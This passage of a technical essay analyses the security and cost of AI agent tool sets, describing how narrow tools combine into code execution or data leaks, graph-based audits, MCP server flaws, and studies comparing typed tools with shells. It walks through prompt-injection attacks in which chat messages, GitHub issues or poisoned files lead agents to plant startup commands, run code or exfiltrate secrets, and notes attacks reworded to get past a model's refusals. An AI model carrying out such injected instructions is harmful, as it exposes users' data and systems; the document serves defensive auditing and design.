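Other arguments are less obviously programs. A tool for writing letters may accept a template such as `Dear {{name}}`, and many template engines evaluate whatever expression is between the braces. A search tool may accept a filter such as `amount > 100`. If its developer passes that string to Python's `eval`, which evaluates text as Python, the tool is a Python runner. The Unix utility `awk` is mostly used to pick columns out of text, but it is a full programming language and, like `find`, can start other commands.

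A tool that accepts programs as input can undo the benefit of restricting the language an agent uses for its plans. CaMeL's interpreter doesn't allow recursion and Monty provides no file access, but if a developer connects either one to a tool that accepts `awk` scripts, the model can write in `awk` what the interpreter forbids. TACIT has the same weakness when a snippet starts an external program.

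The damage that a program passed in a tool argument can do depends on what its interpreter can reach. A query running under an account that can only read one table might waste processor time, but it can't delete anything or contact anyone. A reviewer therefore needs to know what will interpret each argument, and with what rights.

### Writing what another tool runs

For the failing-test task, a careful developer might offer three tools:

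```
read_file(path)
edit_file(path, old_text, new_text)
run_tests()
```

Although none of the tools accepts a command, `edit_file` and `run_tests` together do what `run_shell` does, in two calls instead of one. The agent can use `edit_file` to put any program in a test file, then call `run_tests` to run it. The model can then read the output in the test results and try something else.

Making the test files read-only doesn't prevent this, because the tests load the source files and run them. It does stop the agent from weakening the tests until they pass, so it is still worth doing.

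A program outside the agent's tool set may run text that the agent writes. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, describe an agent that can read a chat channel and write files. An attacker posts a message instructing the agent to add a line to a file of commands that the user's shell runs at startup, and the line runs the next time the user opens a terminal. An attacker could use scheduled jobs, build settings and git hooks (scripts that git runs automatically) in a similar way.

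A file in Python's pickle data format can contain code that runs when a program loads it. In *ACaM*, Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026) built two attacks in which an agent loaded such a file at startup and ran the planted code before its model had made any decision. The attacker needed write access to the file, which a file-writing tool might provide. In another of their attacks, a poisoned task file led the model to write a script. One part of the agent saved the script and another ran it, deleting project files.

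### Reading with one tool and sending with another

Combining a reading tool with a sending tool can cause harm that neither could cause alone, even though it doesn't let an agent run programs. Suppose an office assistant has eight tools that read private data and five that send something out. It can pair them in 40 ways. Adding a sixth sender, even a harmless tool for posting to a calendar, creates eight more pairs. Odersky and colleagues point out that approving each step separately can let an agent read a secret in one step and send it out in a later one.

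Narrow tools can combine because every result passes through the model, which can copy text from any result into any free-text argument. Nobody has to connect the mailbox to the calendar. An attacker also needs a way to instruct the model, and a tool that reads web pages or mail provides one. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025) calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication the "lethal trifecta". Invariant Labs (2025), a security research group, gives a real example in which a malicious issue (a bug report or request) on GitHub led an agent to leak data from a repository it could access.

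Tools that can send data out are easy to overlook. A tool can do this through any argument that an outsider can later read. Zhao and colleagues' examples include tools that create a task, add text to a document and name a folder in an online music collection.

### Auditing a tool set as a graph

Invariant Labs argues that a proper review must consider every possible combination of tools. The office assistant's 13 tools have 8,191 combinations, even before a reviewer considers the order of the calls. Drawing the tools as a graph makes it unnecessary to list them all. A reviewer can do this by hand for a small tool set:

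1. Draw a node for the model, each tool, each place where data is stored, and anything outside the agent that uses the stored data.
2. Draw an arrow wherever data can pass from one node to another. Reading tools have arrows to the model, and the model has arrows to the tools whose arguments it writes.
3. Mark where outside text enters, where secrets are, where data can run as code, and where data can leave.
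4. If ordinary code restricts what can pass along an arrow, write the restriction beside it. An instruction telling the model not to send something doesn't count.
5. Compute what can reach what.

The last step follows this procedure:

```
repeat until no new arrows appear:
    for each node R that runs code:
        if a path leads from the model to R:
            add arrows to R from everything its account can read
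            add arrows from R to everything its account
                can change or contact

general execution: a path leads from the model to a node that runs code
possible leak:     a path leads from a secret to an exit
```

The loop is necessary because a program the agent has written can do anything its account can do, so one path to a code runner may create many others. The loop always ends because a finite set of nodes can have only a finite number of arrows. The result is close to Miller's cruder estimate of authority, but somewhat more precise where a reviewer has read the code and can restrict an arrow.

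The procedure starts from the model because the model may misuse a tool by mistake, even without an attacker. If outside text can also reach the model, a stranger may be able to trigger the same actions.

Here is the graph for the invoice task, leaving out `list_invoices`, which only supplies ids:

```
invoices -> read_invoice -> model
model -> record_amount -> amounts      [one number per invoice]
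amounts -> send_total -> accounts team [one number]
model -> final answer -> user          [free text]
```

No node in the graph runs anything the model writes, so the tools don't combine into general execution. No arrow leads from the user's private keys to the model or to an exit. But the graph shows that a supplier's text can influence the total and the final answer. These two weaknesses remained when the task used typed tools.

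If the developer adds `fetch_url` so that the agent can look up exchange rates, the graph gains a path from every invoice, through the model, to any server on the internet. A tool called `exchange_rate(currency, date)` that always contacts the same service would supply the same information but send out only a currency code and a date.

The failing-test task gives a very different result:

```
repository -> read_file -> model -> edit_file -> repository
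repository -> run_tests                [runs code]
run_tests -> model                     [test output]
```

The model can change what `run_tests` executes by editing the repository, so the agent has general execution. If the tests run under the user's ordinary account, they can read the user's private keys and stored logins and send them over the network, even though the developer never supplied a tool for sending data. The three typed tools then give the agent all the excess authority that a shell would.

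### What automated audits find

Large agents have too many connections to draw by hand. Santra and colleagues' program, ACaM, builds a similar graph from an agent's Python code. It labels data as public, internal or secret, then follows the labels through files, shared memory and network calls. A language model helps with questions that can't be settled from the code's structure, such as whether a condition checks the user's privileges, but its answers can't override facts established by the code analysis.

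In the running example, a news tool stores its access token in memory that it shares with other tools. A second tool synchronises the user's preferences by sending all of that memory, including the token, to a server. Each tool looks harmless alone, and neither tool's description mentions this behaviour, so a reviewer who drew the graph from the descriptions would miss the path.

Santra and colleagues planted leaks in 14 versions of real agents and scored how fully each method reconstructed each leak's route. ACaM scored 0.98 out of 1, and the better of the two language models working alone scored 0.90. The models usually identified the secret and its exit point, but they failed to give every step in between in 40% of cases, compared with 7% for ACaM.

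Santra and colleagues ran ACaM on 43 unmodified agents from GitHub, and it reported 107 paths to code execution and 16 that exposed secrets. They confirmed by hand that each of these paths existed in the code. ACaM also reported 64 SQL injection paths, including cases where a model-written query could reach data outside its intended scope. Some of the code-execution paths lead to a Python interpreter that the developer included deliberately, so the 107 paths can't all be attributed to narrow tools combining by accident.

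They also built ten working attacks, six of which could run arbitrary code. All ten succeeded on a small model with little safety training and on Claude Haiku 4.5, although Haiku blocked the blunter prompts until the attackers reworded them more subtly. The tests didn't include larger models.

ACaM makes the worst-case assumption that any tool result in the model's context could influence any tool the model can call, and it does not account for code that cleans the data. This can produce false alarms. ACaM can also miss real paths, for example when a program assembles a file name as it runs. Language support is another limit. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* reports that another scanner (2026) caught both of the vulnerable Python servers in a test collection by reading their code, but none of the seven written in JavaScript. Running the JavaScript servers exposed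 all seven as vulnerable.

### The study of MCP toolchains

Zhao and colleagues measured how common the tools needed for a read-then-send attack are. They collected 1,360 public MCP servers offering 12,230 tools. A language model read the tools' descriptions and schemas, and three reviewers checked its answers, which left 5,666 possible risks. The researchers then tried these tools in the Cursor editor and confirmed 1,062 of them (8.7% of all the tools). Of the servers, 370 (27.2%) had at least one confirmed tool.

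| What the tool can do | Tools | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Bring in text that an outsider may control | 487 | 128 |
| Read private data | 406 | 155 |
| Send data out | 190 | 96 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

Zhao and colleagues call a tool exploitable because of what it can do, so a mail tool can count simply because it sends mail. The 27.2% of servers with such tools don't necessarily have bugs. Only two servers had all three abilities, so the danger mostly arises when a user installs several servers together, a combination that no single server's developer can see.

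The true share may be higher. The researchers couldn't register for the outside services that about 30% of the servers required, and some other servers didn't run reliably. Their first screening also relied on descriptions, so it could have missed abilities the descriptions left out.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether tools could be combined to leak private data by building ten chains of three popular tools and trying each chain ten times. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The most reliable chain, which fetched a web page, read a local file and sent an email, worked eight times. The chain that always failed was meant to copy work plans into the name of a music folder. The researchers think it is harder to lead a model from one tool to another when the tools are not closely related.

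The graph shows which leaks are possible, but how often they happen depends heavily on the model. On the chain that ended with an email, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while DeepSeek-R1 gave in to 45 of 60 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 53 of 75. Better models may not solve the problem, though, because the researchers used only three fixed styles of prompt, and attackers who adapt do better, as Anthropic found with a newer model. The tests also ran without human approval of each call, and how often people work that way is a separate question.

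### Flaws in official file and git servers

An audit of how tools combine is reliable only if the tools' code enforces the restrictions the reviewer relies on. If the reviewer writes "this folder only" beside a file tool, that tool's code has to block access to every other folder.

The official MCP file server didn't always do so. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) describes a flaw in how it compared paths (CVE numbers identify publicly known security flaws). The server could accept a path that merely began with the same characters as a permitted folder, so permission for `/work/data` might also cover `/work/data-old`. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), links inside a permitted folder could also lead to files outside it. Mistakes like these make a path allowlist weaker than a table of handles. Later versions fixed both flaws.

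The official git server had three flaws. One tool could create a repository in any folder the server could access, according to *CVE-2025-68143 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. The maintainers removed that tool. Another flaw let requests bypass the limit on which repositories the server could use. The third was a small case of a program inside an argument. NVD's *CVE-2025-68144 Detail* says that the server passed some arguments straight to the git command, which could interpret a value as a command-line option and overwrite a file. The corrected server checks that the value refers to something in the repository's history.

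Cyata, the security company that found these flaws, reports in *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* that an attacker could combine them with the file server to execute code. Neither server has a tool for running programs. Cyata advised users to review which servers they run together, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server*.

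A few flaws can't show how often narrow tools fail, and a shell under the same account would have allowed all of this without any flaw. But the git server was a reference implementation, meant to show developers how to expose repositories safely (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Developers with less experience probably make similar mistakes.

### Closing the dangerous paths

For a program inside an argument, the usual remedy is a parameterised query. The developer writes the query and leaves a blank for the value:

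```sql
SELECT date, amount FROM payments WHERE supplier_id = ?
```

The database fixes the structure of the query before it inserts the value. If the model supplies a piece of SQL in place of an id, the database looks for a supplier with that text as its id and finds none. This works when the developer knows the queries in advance. An agent like Vercel's d0 has to write new queries, so its protection comes from an account that can read only the permitted data. Neither remedy has an equivalent for the model's own input. Santra and colleagues observe that a prompt has no boundary between data and instructions.

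The remedy for write-then-run combinations is the separate sandbox already suggested for the tests, with no network access or credentials. The agent still has general execution, but in the graph the runner connects only to a copy of the repository and the test output. The developer should also keep secrets out of that copy, because the model can read them there and might pass them on through another tool.

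Dividing readers and senders between agents reduces the number of pairs. If the office assistant is split into one agent with four readers and two senders and another with four readers and three senders, the total falls from 40 pairs to 8 + 12 = 20. The split helps most if the agent that reads web pages holds no private data. If the two agents can exchange free text, all 40 pairs return, so they should pass each other only numbers, dates or choices from a list.

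Separating tools in time needs similar care. Iyer and Babu hide risky tools until the task needs them. But if an agent reads private files while the tools for sending messages are hidden, and gets one later in the same conversation, it can still leak the files because their contents remain in the model's context. The developer has to start a fresh conversation or keep the sending tools hidden from then on. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose labelling MCP tools by capability, confidentiality and trust, so that ordinary code can enforce rules about data flows and the order of calls. For example, a rule might forbid the agent from sending any outside message after it has read a confidential file.

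That rule would also stop an agent from summarising a confidential file and sending the summary to a lawyer at the user's request. Many legitimate tasks consist of reading something and sending it to someone, and for those the system has to check which data goes to whom. CaMeL, CXI and PACE do this by tracking data through the task. Tracking is difficult once a value has entered a model's context, because anything the model writes afterwards might depend on it. A cautious tracker then has to treat all the model's later output as secret, which blocks a lot of useful work. CaMeL and TACIT partly avoid the problem by letting programs handle values that the main model never sees.

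Data-flow tracking may reduce attacks without eliminating them. *A2M* (2026) tests ways of hijacking agents through MCP tools. Against an agent running GLM-4.6, three kinds of attack succeeded 64–93% of the time without a defence and 11–23% of the time with a form of data-flow tracking.

### Which work can avoid general execution

Agents can do much office work without general execution. Processing invoices, booking rooms, sorting support requests and updating customer records produce values or messages that other programs treat as data. If the developer also fixes the queries and limits the recipients, the tool list describes fairly well what the agent can do.

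Some ordinary-looking work is less safe than it seems because another program later interprets the output. A spreadsheet program evaluates a cell that begins with an equals sign, and a browser may run a script in a web page. In one of Santra and colleagues' attacks, a script stored in an agent's output ran in the browser of anyone who viewed it. A tool that writes cells or pages can often prevent this by storing everything as plain text. Data analysis may require the agent to write queries or short programs, but these can run with read access to one dataset and no network access.

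Software development is hard to restrict this way because its product is code. An agent that can't run the code it has changed can't find out whether the bug is gone, and any tool that runs the code for it lets it execute code it wrote. A sandbox can contain the tests, but if someone accepts the patch, it will run on machines outside the sandbox's limits.

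## What narrow tools cost in task success

Narrow tools that limit an agent's authority may also limit the work it can finish. Supporters of the shell raise three objections to them. Developers don't write tools for tasks they didn't foresee. A long list of tools takes up space in the model's input and makes the right one harder to pick. A job that one script could do may take dozens of separate calls, each needing another turn of the model. Several experiments, most from 2026, test these claims by keeping the model fixed and changing its tools.

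### Tasks nobody foresaw

The clearest evidence for this cost comes from ServiceNow, a company whose software runs IT help desks. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, gave four models 729 office tasks on three platforms: ServiceNow's own, GitLab (for software projects) and ERPNext (for business records such as orders and invoices). One version of the agent had the tools of a public MCP server for the platform. Another had a terminal, from which it sent its own requests to the platform's API, the interface that lets programs control a service. The terminal agent's lead was 35 to 40 percentage points, depending on the model. It was smallest with GPT-5.4:

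| Platform | Tools on the MCP server | Success with MCP tools | Success with a terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | 83 | 18.5% | 77.0% |
| GitLab | 81 | 47.9% | 71.3% |
| ERPNext | 7 | 62.8% | 70.0% |
| All tasks | | 38.8% | 73.5% |

One task was to order an iPad. The MCP agent found it in the catalogue, but no tool could place an order, so it filed a support ticket and failed the task. The terminal agent garbled its data and sent requests to addresses that didn't exist, but it kept trying alternatives until the order went through.

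ERPNext's seven tools worked better than ServiceNow's 83 because they could create, read, change or delete any type of record. Bechard and colleagues also gave the model a single tool, `api_call`, that could make any request to the platform, and this closed most of the gap with the terminal. Most of the terminal's advantage therefore came from unrestricted access to the API rather than the ability to run programs.

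An agent with only `api_call` has much less authority than one with a shell, but it can still do anything on the platform that its login permits, including actions that a narrow tool set would leave out.

The MCP agents couldn't order the iPad because Bechard and colleagues used public servers as they found them, and nobody had written an ordering tool. The tool wasn't withheld for safety, and a developer could add `order_item(item_id, quantity)` without giving the agent any other power. The 35 to 40 point loss therefore measures how badly those servers fit the tasks, and agents with tools written for the job would probably lose less. They might still lose something, since the MCP agents did worse even on tasks that every version of the agent could in principle do. This happened because their tools fixed which fields they could set and how they could search.

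A terminal can't do everything either. ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user, but the feature depends on browser cookies, and the terminal agent failed every task that needed it.

When the tools do cover the task, the gap can disappear. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) gave agents one GitHub task: find an issue, create a branch, apply a patch, commit it, open a pull request and count the files in a folder. Some runs used GitHub's official MCP server, which has 44 tools, and others used `gh`, GitHub's command-line program. The MCP runs also had a shell for local work, but the shell had no GitHub login. Each setup succeeded in 16 of 19 runs, and in 25 of 29 in a later round of repeats. A single task can't reveal small differences, but a gap as large as the one on ServiceNow would have shown.

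An agent can also ask for more access as it works. PORTICO's temporary grants let agents do most of the work that a fixed, narrow set of files had blocked, but only where its contract provided for the need in advance.

### Long lists of tools

The model remembers nothing between requests, so the runtime normally sends it the whole list of tools again on every turn. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of an agent connected to five MCP servers, with 58 tools whose definitions take about 55,000 tokens. Over a job of 20 turns, that comes to:

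```
55,000 tokens / 58 tools          = about 950 tokens per tool
58 tools x 950 tokens x 20 turns  = about 1.1 million tokens
```

Model providers charge less for text they have just processed. With a 90% discount on repeats, the 20 turns would cost as much as about 160,000 tokens at full price. But the definitions would still fill more than a quarter of a 200,000-token context window on every turn. A shell needs one definition, however many programs the agent runs through it.

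This arithmetic is a poor guide to how many tokens an agent uses in total. Alier Forment and colleagues cite a widely repeated estimate that MCP uses 35 times as many tokens as command-line tools. In their own test, the same model and agent program completed the job both ways in 13 cases. In those cases, MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as the command line, with a median of 0.93. The choice of agent program made a larger and more consistent difference. Even with no MCP server attached, the program that used the most tokens used 28 times as many as the one that used the fewest.

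Long tool lists can also make models choose badly. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) reports that as tool definitions filled more of the input, the share of cases in which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19%. With 120 tools, Qwen3-MAX took more than 100 seconds to choose a tool and write the call. In *ComplexMCP* (2026), several models completed fewer tasks as the researchers added irrelevant tools.

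Other tests found little harm from extra tools. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) tested removing two MCP servers that were irrelevant to an agent's 25 tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex went from eight tasks completed to nine, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at nine. In *InData* (2025), which used 100 data-analysis tools, small models did better when they saw only the tools a question needed, but large models did better with all 100. Results on GitLab and ServiceNow differed widely even though their servers had almost the same number of tools, so the length of the list can't have been the main cause of that gap.

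Anthropic's remedy is tool search. The model starts with a search tool and perhaps a few tools it uses often. If it needs to open a pull request, it searches for "github" and receives the matching tool definitions. In Anthropic's example, this cuts what the model reads before starting work from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. In its internal tests with large tool libraries, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 gained fewer points because it failed less often to begin with, but tool search removed over 40% of the failures for both models. Anthropic sells this feature and doesn't say how many tasks it tested, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

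One agent program in the GitHub test, Hermes, worked in a similar way. It sent seven tool definitions with each request, while the other programs sent all 44 of GitHub's, and it used about a third as many tokens. Hermes was the only program in the test that worked this way, so other differences might explain its lower token use.

Tool search doesn't reduce an agent's authority, because the agent can still find and call every tool in the library. The filters that remove tools for security also shorten the list. Long lists are mainly a problem for general assistants. An agent with only the four invoice tools hardly has this problem, and Anthropic considers tool search less useful with fewer than ten tools.

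### Many calls or one script

In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent has to find which members of a 20-person team went over their travel budget. It has typed tools that list the team, fetch one person's expenses and look up a budget. If it calls them one at a time, it has to fetch expenses 20 times. More than 2,000 expense items enter the model's context, and the model has to add them up itself.

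In what Anthropic calls programmatic tool calling, the model writes a short Python script that runs in a sandbox and calls the same tools. The script does the sums, and the model sees only the two or three people who overspent. On complex research tasks, this cut average token use by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy improved less, from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of finding information and from 46.5% to 51.2% on another benchmark.

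The script can call only the tools the developer has made available to it, so this is a form of the fourth approach, code restricted to granted capabilities. This approach recovers much of a shell's efficiency without giving the agent a shell on the user's machine. The extra steps come from calling tools one at a time, and narrow tools don't have to be called that way.

### Tools the model already knows

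Like Haldar, *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) argues that models do well with shell commands because they saw so many in training. If so, part of the gap comes from how companies have trained their models, and more training with typed tools would shrink it.

*Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) tests whether the form of a call matters by giving six models the same actions either as MCP tools or as text commands. The models did household chores, shopping and science tasks in simulated settings. The command line accepted only a fixed list of commands, so both versions were equally narrow. Commands did better in ten of the 18 combinations of model and setting, and typed tools in the other eight. The largest gap was for Qwen3-14B on household chores, which scored 56.7 with commands and 20.1 with tools. On shopping, the same model did better with tools, 64.4 against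 59.5. Commands should have done better more consistently if familiarity with shells were the deciding factor.

In some of the failures, the model chose a valid action but wrote the call incorrectly. Shi, Pang and Li built a runtime that records the chosen action and, if the call is malformed, asks the model to rewrite only the call. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved in all three settings with both forms, by up to nine points. A better runtime can therefore recover some of the task success lost with typed tools.

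The GitHub test doesn't support a simple training explanation either. Two of the three command-line failures came from a small model with 27 billion parameters. Under that explanation, a small model would be expected to struggle most with MCP, because it has less room for conventions it has rarely seen. Without that model, the command line failed once in 14 runs and MCP three times in 14, which is too few to show much.

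There is better evidence that models benefit from knowing a particular service. Bechard and colleagues let the terminal agent save notes as it worked. On GitLab it wrote two files and its success rate rose by 1.6 points. On ERPNext, a less common platform, it wrote 25 files and gained 5.3 points. The model apparently already knew most of what it needed about GitLab. Odersky and colleagues gave a similar explanation for TACIT's slightly lower score on software problems.

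Sample calls can make up for some missing training. A schema may define a due date as a string without giving its format, or include an optional contact field in a support ticket without explaining when to fill it in. When Anthropic added sample calls to its tool definitions, accuracy on complicated arguments rose from 72% to 90%.

None of these experiments trained one model on both kinds of tool and compared the results, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from training.

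### Customer service

Customer-service agents mostly handle requests that a company can list in advance, such as changing a booking or returning an order, so a developer can write a typed tool for each. In tau2-bench, the simulated airline and shop used to test TACIT, the agent has functions designed for such requests. Calling them from typed code instead of one at a time made only a small difference. Tools from a general-purpose server that nobody has adapted to the requests can lead to much larger losses, as they did on ServiceNow.

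Failing an unusual request may also matter less to a company than it does in a benchmark. Bechard and colleagues rightly counted the iPad ticket as a failure, because the task was to place the order. But a company might prefer an agent that passes an unexpected request to a person over one that works out its own way to spend money.

### Data queries

A more specialised tool did better than the shell on questions about structured data in a test that Vercel published with Braintrust. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered questions about a collection of GitHub issues and pull requests. A simple question was how many open issues mentioned "security", and a harder one was which bug reports someone later claimed to have fixed. One agent could query a database, one could search and read files, and one could use a shell on the same files.

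| Tools | Accuracy | Average tokens | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL queries | 100% | 155,531 | $0.51 | 45 seconds |
| File search and reading | 63.0% | 1,275,871 | $3.89 | 126 seconds |
| Shell | 52.7% | 1,062,031 | $3.34 | 401 seconds |

The shell agent wrote long, expert chains of commands, but often got the wrong answer. The agent with only file tools was more accurate and much faster, although it used more tokens.

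These first figures make the shell look worse than it was. Some commands timed out because the shell program was slow to check 68,000 files. A data-loading mistake made some counts wrong by one, and five of the expected answers were wrong or ambiguous. The gap narrowed considerably after the two companies fixed these problems.

They then gave an agent both SQL and a shell. It queried the database, then checked the result by searching the files. This agent consistently reached 100% accuracy, while the agent with SQL alone occasionally made a mistake, but the checking roughly doubled token use. Arize, a software vendor, likewise found in its own test that an agent using SQL was more accurate overall than one that saw a database presented as files.

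An agent that can only query a database through a read-only account has far less authority than one with an ordinary shell, even though each SQL query is a program. In this test, the SQL agent was also cheaper and more accurate. Vercel's d0 agent likewise kept a separate tool for SQL.

### Software development

Two projects from 2024 shaped the debate about coding tools. SWE-agent gave a model purpose-built commands for searching, viewing and editing code, and did better than an agent with a plain shell. *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (2026) still cites it as evidence that purpose-built tools substantially outperform generic ones. In CodeAct, models did better when they acted by writing Python than when they called tools one at a time.

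Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) write in *The Devil Is in the Interface* that designs like these usually change both what an agent can do and how it does it. Coding agents have moved partly back to the shell. SWE-agent's successor, mini-SWE-agent, uses only bash, and the SWE-bench coding benchmark has a separate leaderboard for bash-only agents.

Xu and colleagues compared an agent that had only bash with several alternatives that could do much the same things. Three models attempted each of 65 real bugs ten times with every set of tools. For a given model, the share of attempts that fixed the bug was similar with bash alone, with bash plus small tools for searching and editing, and with only Python. Purpose-built tools didn't show the large advantage they once had over a shell.

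The small tools did make success more repeatable. The table shows the estimated chance that an agent would fix a bug in nine attempts out of nine, averaged over all the bugs:

| Model | Bash only | Bash and small tools | Python only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 2.0% | 9.4% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26.6% | 28.0% | 24.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 28.3% | 25.2% |

Qwen3Coder, the weakest of the three models, gained the most. Xu and colleagues think this is because the small tools prevented malformed commands and broken edits, which weaker models make more often. The stronger models gained less and used more tokens, since they split work into several calls they would otherwise have combined into one command. Python was the most efficient, with 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% fewer tokens than bash.

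However, the agents with small tools also kept bash. The experiment shows that typed tools can help a coding agent that has a shell, but it doesn't measure how much an agent would lose without one.

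## What narrow tools cost to build and maintain

Agents failed to order an iPad on ServiceNow because nobody had written a tool for it. A service may offer thousands of operations, and each one needs a wrapper, which is the code that turns it into a tool. A shell removes most of this work because the model reads the documentation and writes the request itself.

### The work behind one wrapper

Suppose an agent has to prove to a mail provider that a company owns its domain, by adding a text record to DNS, the internet's directory of domain names. The company's DNS host already has an operation for creating records, but it accepts any domain on the account and any type of record. A narrow tool might look like this:

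```
add_ownership_record(domain, text)
    domain:  one of three domains on a list
    text:    at most 200 characters, starting with "verify="
    fixed:   record type TXT; never replaces an existing record
```

The developer has to find the operation, write code that calls it with a stored credential, and describe the tool clearly enough for a model to choose it. The tests should confirm that good calls work and bad ones fail. Choosing the limits probably takes the most thought, because the host's documentation doesn't specify which three domains belong on the list.

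A narrow tool needs maintenance after release. If the host renames a field, the tool breaks, and if the company buys a fourth domain, the tool blocks legitimate work until someone updates the list. Someone also has to check occasionally that the code does nothing beyond its description. A new model can require changes too, as when Vercel's engineers had to keep readjusting d0's constraints.

Many published MCP servers expose a web API's operations without narrowing what each one can do. In *From REST to MCP* (2025), Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues studied 116 official MCP servers and found that 88.6% relied at least partly on the vendor's existing web API. Of the servers built on such an API, 92% implemented their tools as bare wrappers around it. GitHub's tool for searching repositories, for example, keeps the API's argument names, types and permitted values almost unchanged. A server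 like this limits an agent's authority only by leaving operations out. GitHub's server had 51 tools for an API with over 600 operations, and Slack's had eight for an API with over 200.

### An estimate for a service with 2,500 endpoints

Cloudflare's API has more than 2,500 endpoints, the addresses at which programs request particular operations. The company first built a separate MCP server for each product, with a fixed set of tools. Cloudflare now says that "no collection of hand-maintained servers could keep up" with the whole API. Its newer server has a `search` tool for finding endpoints and an `execute` tool for running code that calls them. (Cloudflare's documentation lists a third tool, which searches the manuals.)

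This rough estimate assumes that each wrapper takes two hours to write, limit and test, and one hour a year to maintain. These hours are guesses, and the totals are proportional to them. For a selective policy, the table uses 19%, the median share of available operations that servers exposed in the study by Mastouri and colleagues. Developers chose which operations to expose, so the share that logs show in use could be quite different.

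| Policy | Tools | Work to build | Work each year | Tokens for definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrap everything | 2,500 | 5,000 hours | 2,500 hours | 1.17 million |
| Wrap what logs show is used | 475 | 950 hours | 475 hours | about 222,000 |
| Search and execute | 2 | One code sandbox and its checks | Upkeep of the sandbox | about 1,000 |

At 1,700 working hours a year, wrapping everything would take one person about three years, and maintenance would then take one and a half full-time jobs. Developers seem unlikely to choose this much work when the agent would still have all the authority of `execute` unless they also added limits.

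Wrapping only the operations that appear in usage logs takes a fifth as much work as wrapping all of them, and it still meaningfully reduces the agent's authority. But logs miss rare operations that matter, such as restoring a deleted record, and they include calls someone made by mistake. They are also no help with a newly launched product, which has no usage history.

Search and execute puts the limits in the credential instead of the tools. A user who connects an agent to Cloudflare's server selects permissions, and the server narrows the access token to match. This takes a few minutes, but the user can choose only from permissions Cloudflare defines. A permission to edit DNS records wouldn't by itself restrict an agent to text records that start with "verify=". A company could combine the two approaches by giving `execute` a read-only token and writing wrappers for the few changes its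 agents make.

Software can write many of the wrappers. Mastouri and colleagues generated servers from 80 OpenAPI specifications, which are machine-readable descriptions of APIs. About 76% of the sampled tools worked at first, and 94.2% did after a program repaired faults in the specifications. Filtering and grouping then cut the median number of tools per API by a third. If Cloudflare's API behaved like that sample, 600 of its 2,500 tools would fail at first and 145 after repair. A person still has to choose the company's limits, because a specification contains only the API's own.

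### Why least privilege is hard to write down in advance

In one of Cloudflare's examples, a user asks an agent to "protect my origin from DDoS attacks", which are floods of traffic meant to knock a server offline. The agent reads the documentation, searches the API and finds ten relevant endpoints. It then discovers that protective rules already exist and might only need adjusting. Nobody could have predicted from the request alone that the agent would need to read those rules and perhaps update them. Permission to update the rules also lets the agent weaken them, because strengthening and weakening a rule use the same operation.

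The right permission can also depend on data that appears during the task. Suppose a developer asks an agent to copy a settings file into a project and publish the project on GitHub. The agent should do so if the file contains only debugging options, but if the file contains an API key, the same two tool calls leak the key. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) saw Claude Haiku 4.5 leak a key this way.

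### Limits for each call

Adam and colleagues, all at Brown University, propose setting the limits separately for every call. In their example, a tool writes a file, as its description says, but also reports the file's size to an outside server. Their system handles such a tool in four steps:

1. The tool's developer puts each action on files or the network inside a small sandbox, which takes its settings from the call.
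2. An ordinary program, with no language model, reads the tool's code and lists every effect it could have. It also checks whether each effect has a sandbox and whether anything in the code could alter the settings.
3. The user's application receives this list, called a synopsis, when it connects to the tool server.
4. Before each call, the application compares the synopsis with the current policy. It either refuses the call or sends along settings for it, such as "write only in the workspace folder".

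The researchers recorded sessions for three scenarios, each in an intended version and a harmful one, and replayed them under four kinds of protection.

| Protection | Intended sessions allowed | Harmful sessions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the tool server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with a sandbox for each call | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

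The fixed sandbox blocked a user-requested change to a shell startup file but let the API key go to GitHub. Code analysis alone couldn't determine which folder a tool would write to, so it rejected every write in that scenario.

Three scenarios written by the system's designers show only that the idea is workable. The researchers also assumed an "oracle" that supplied the right policy before each call, so their system enforces least privilege but doesn't determine which privileges each call needs. A language model could write the policies, as in Progent, but then their correctness would depend on the model's judgement.

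The prototype analyses only tools written in Rust. Adam and colleagues expect more false alarms with Python and JavaScript, which many tool servers are written in. The analysis also doesn't cover what happens inside shell commands, databases or web services, and its network rules work by domain, so they can't distinguish reading a social media post from publishing one. A full system would also need proof that the server is running the analysed code. Developers would have more work on each tool, though the synopsis would make the tool easier to audit.

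### Removing a permission to see if the task still succeeds

*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent needs a permission by taking it away. The paper studies repository rule files, such as `AGENTS.md`, in which a project's developers tell coding agents how to build and test the code. An attacker who can edit such a file can add their own instructions.

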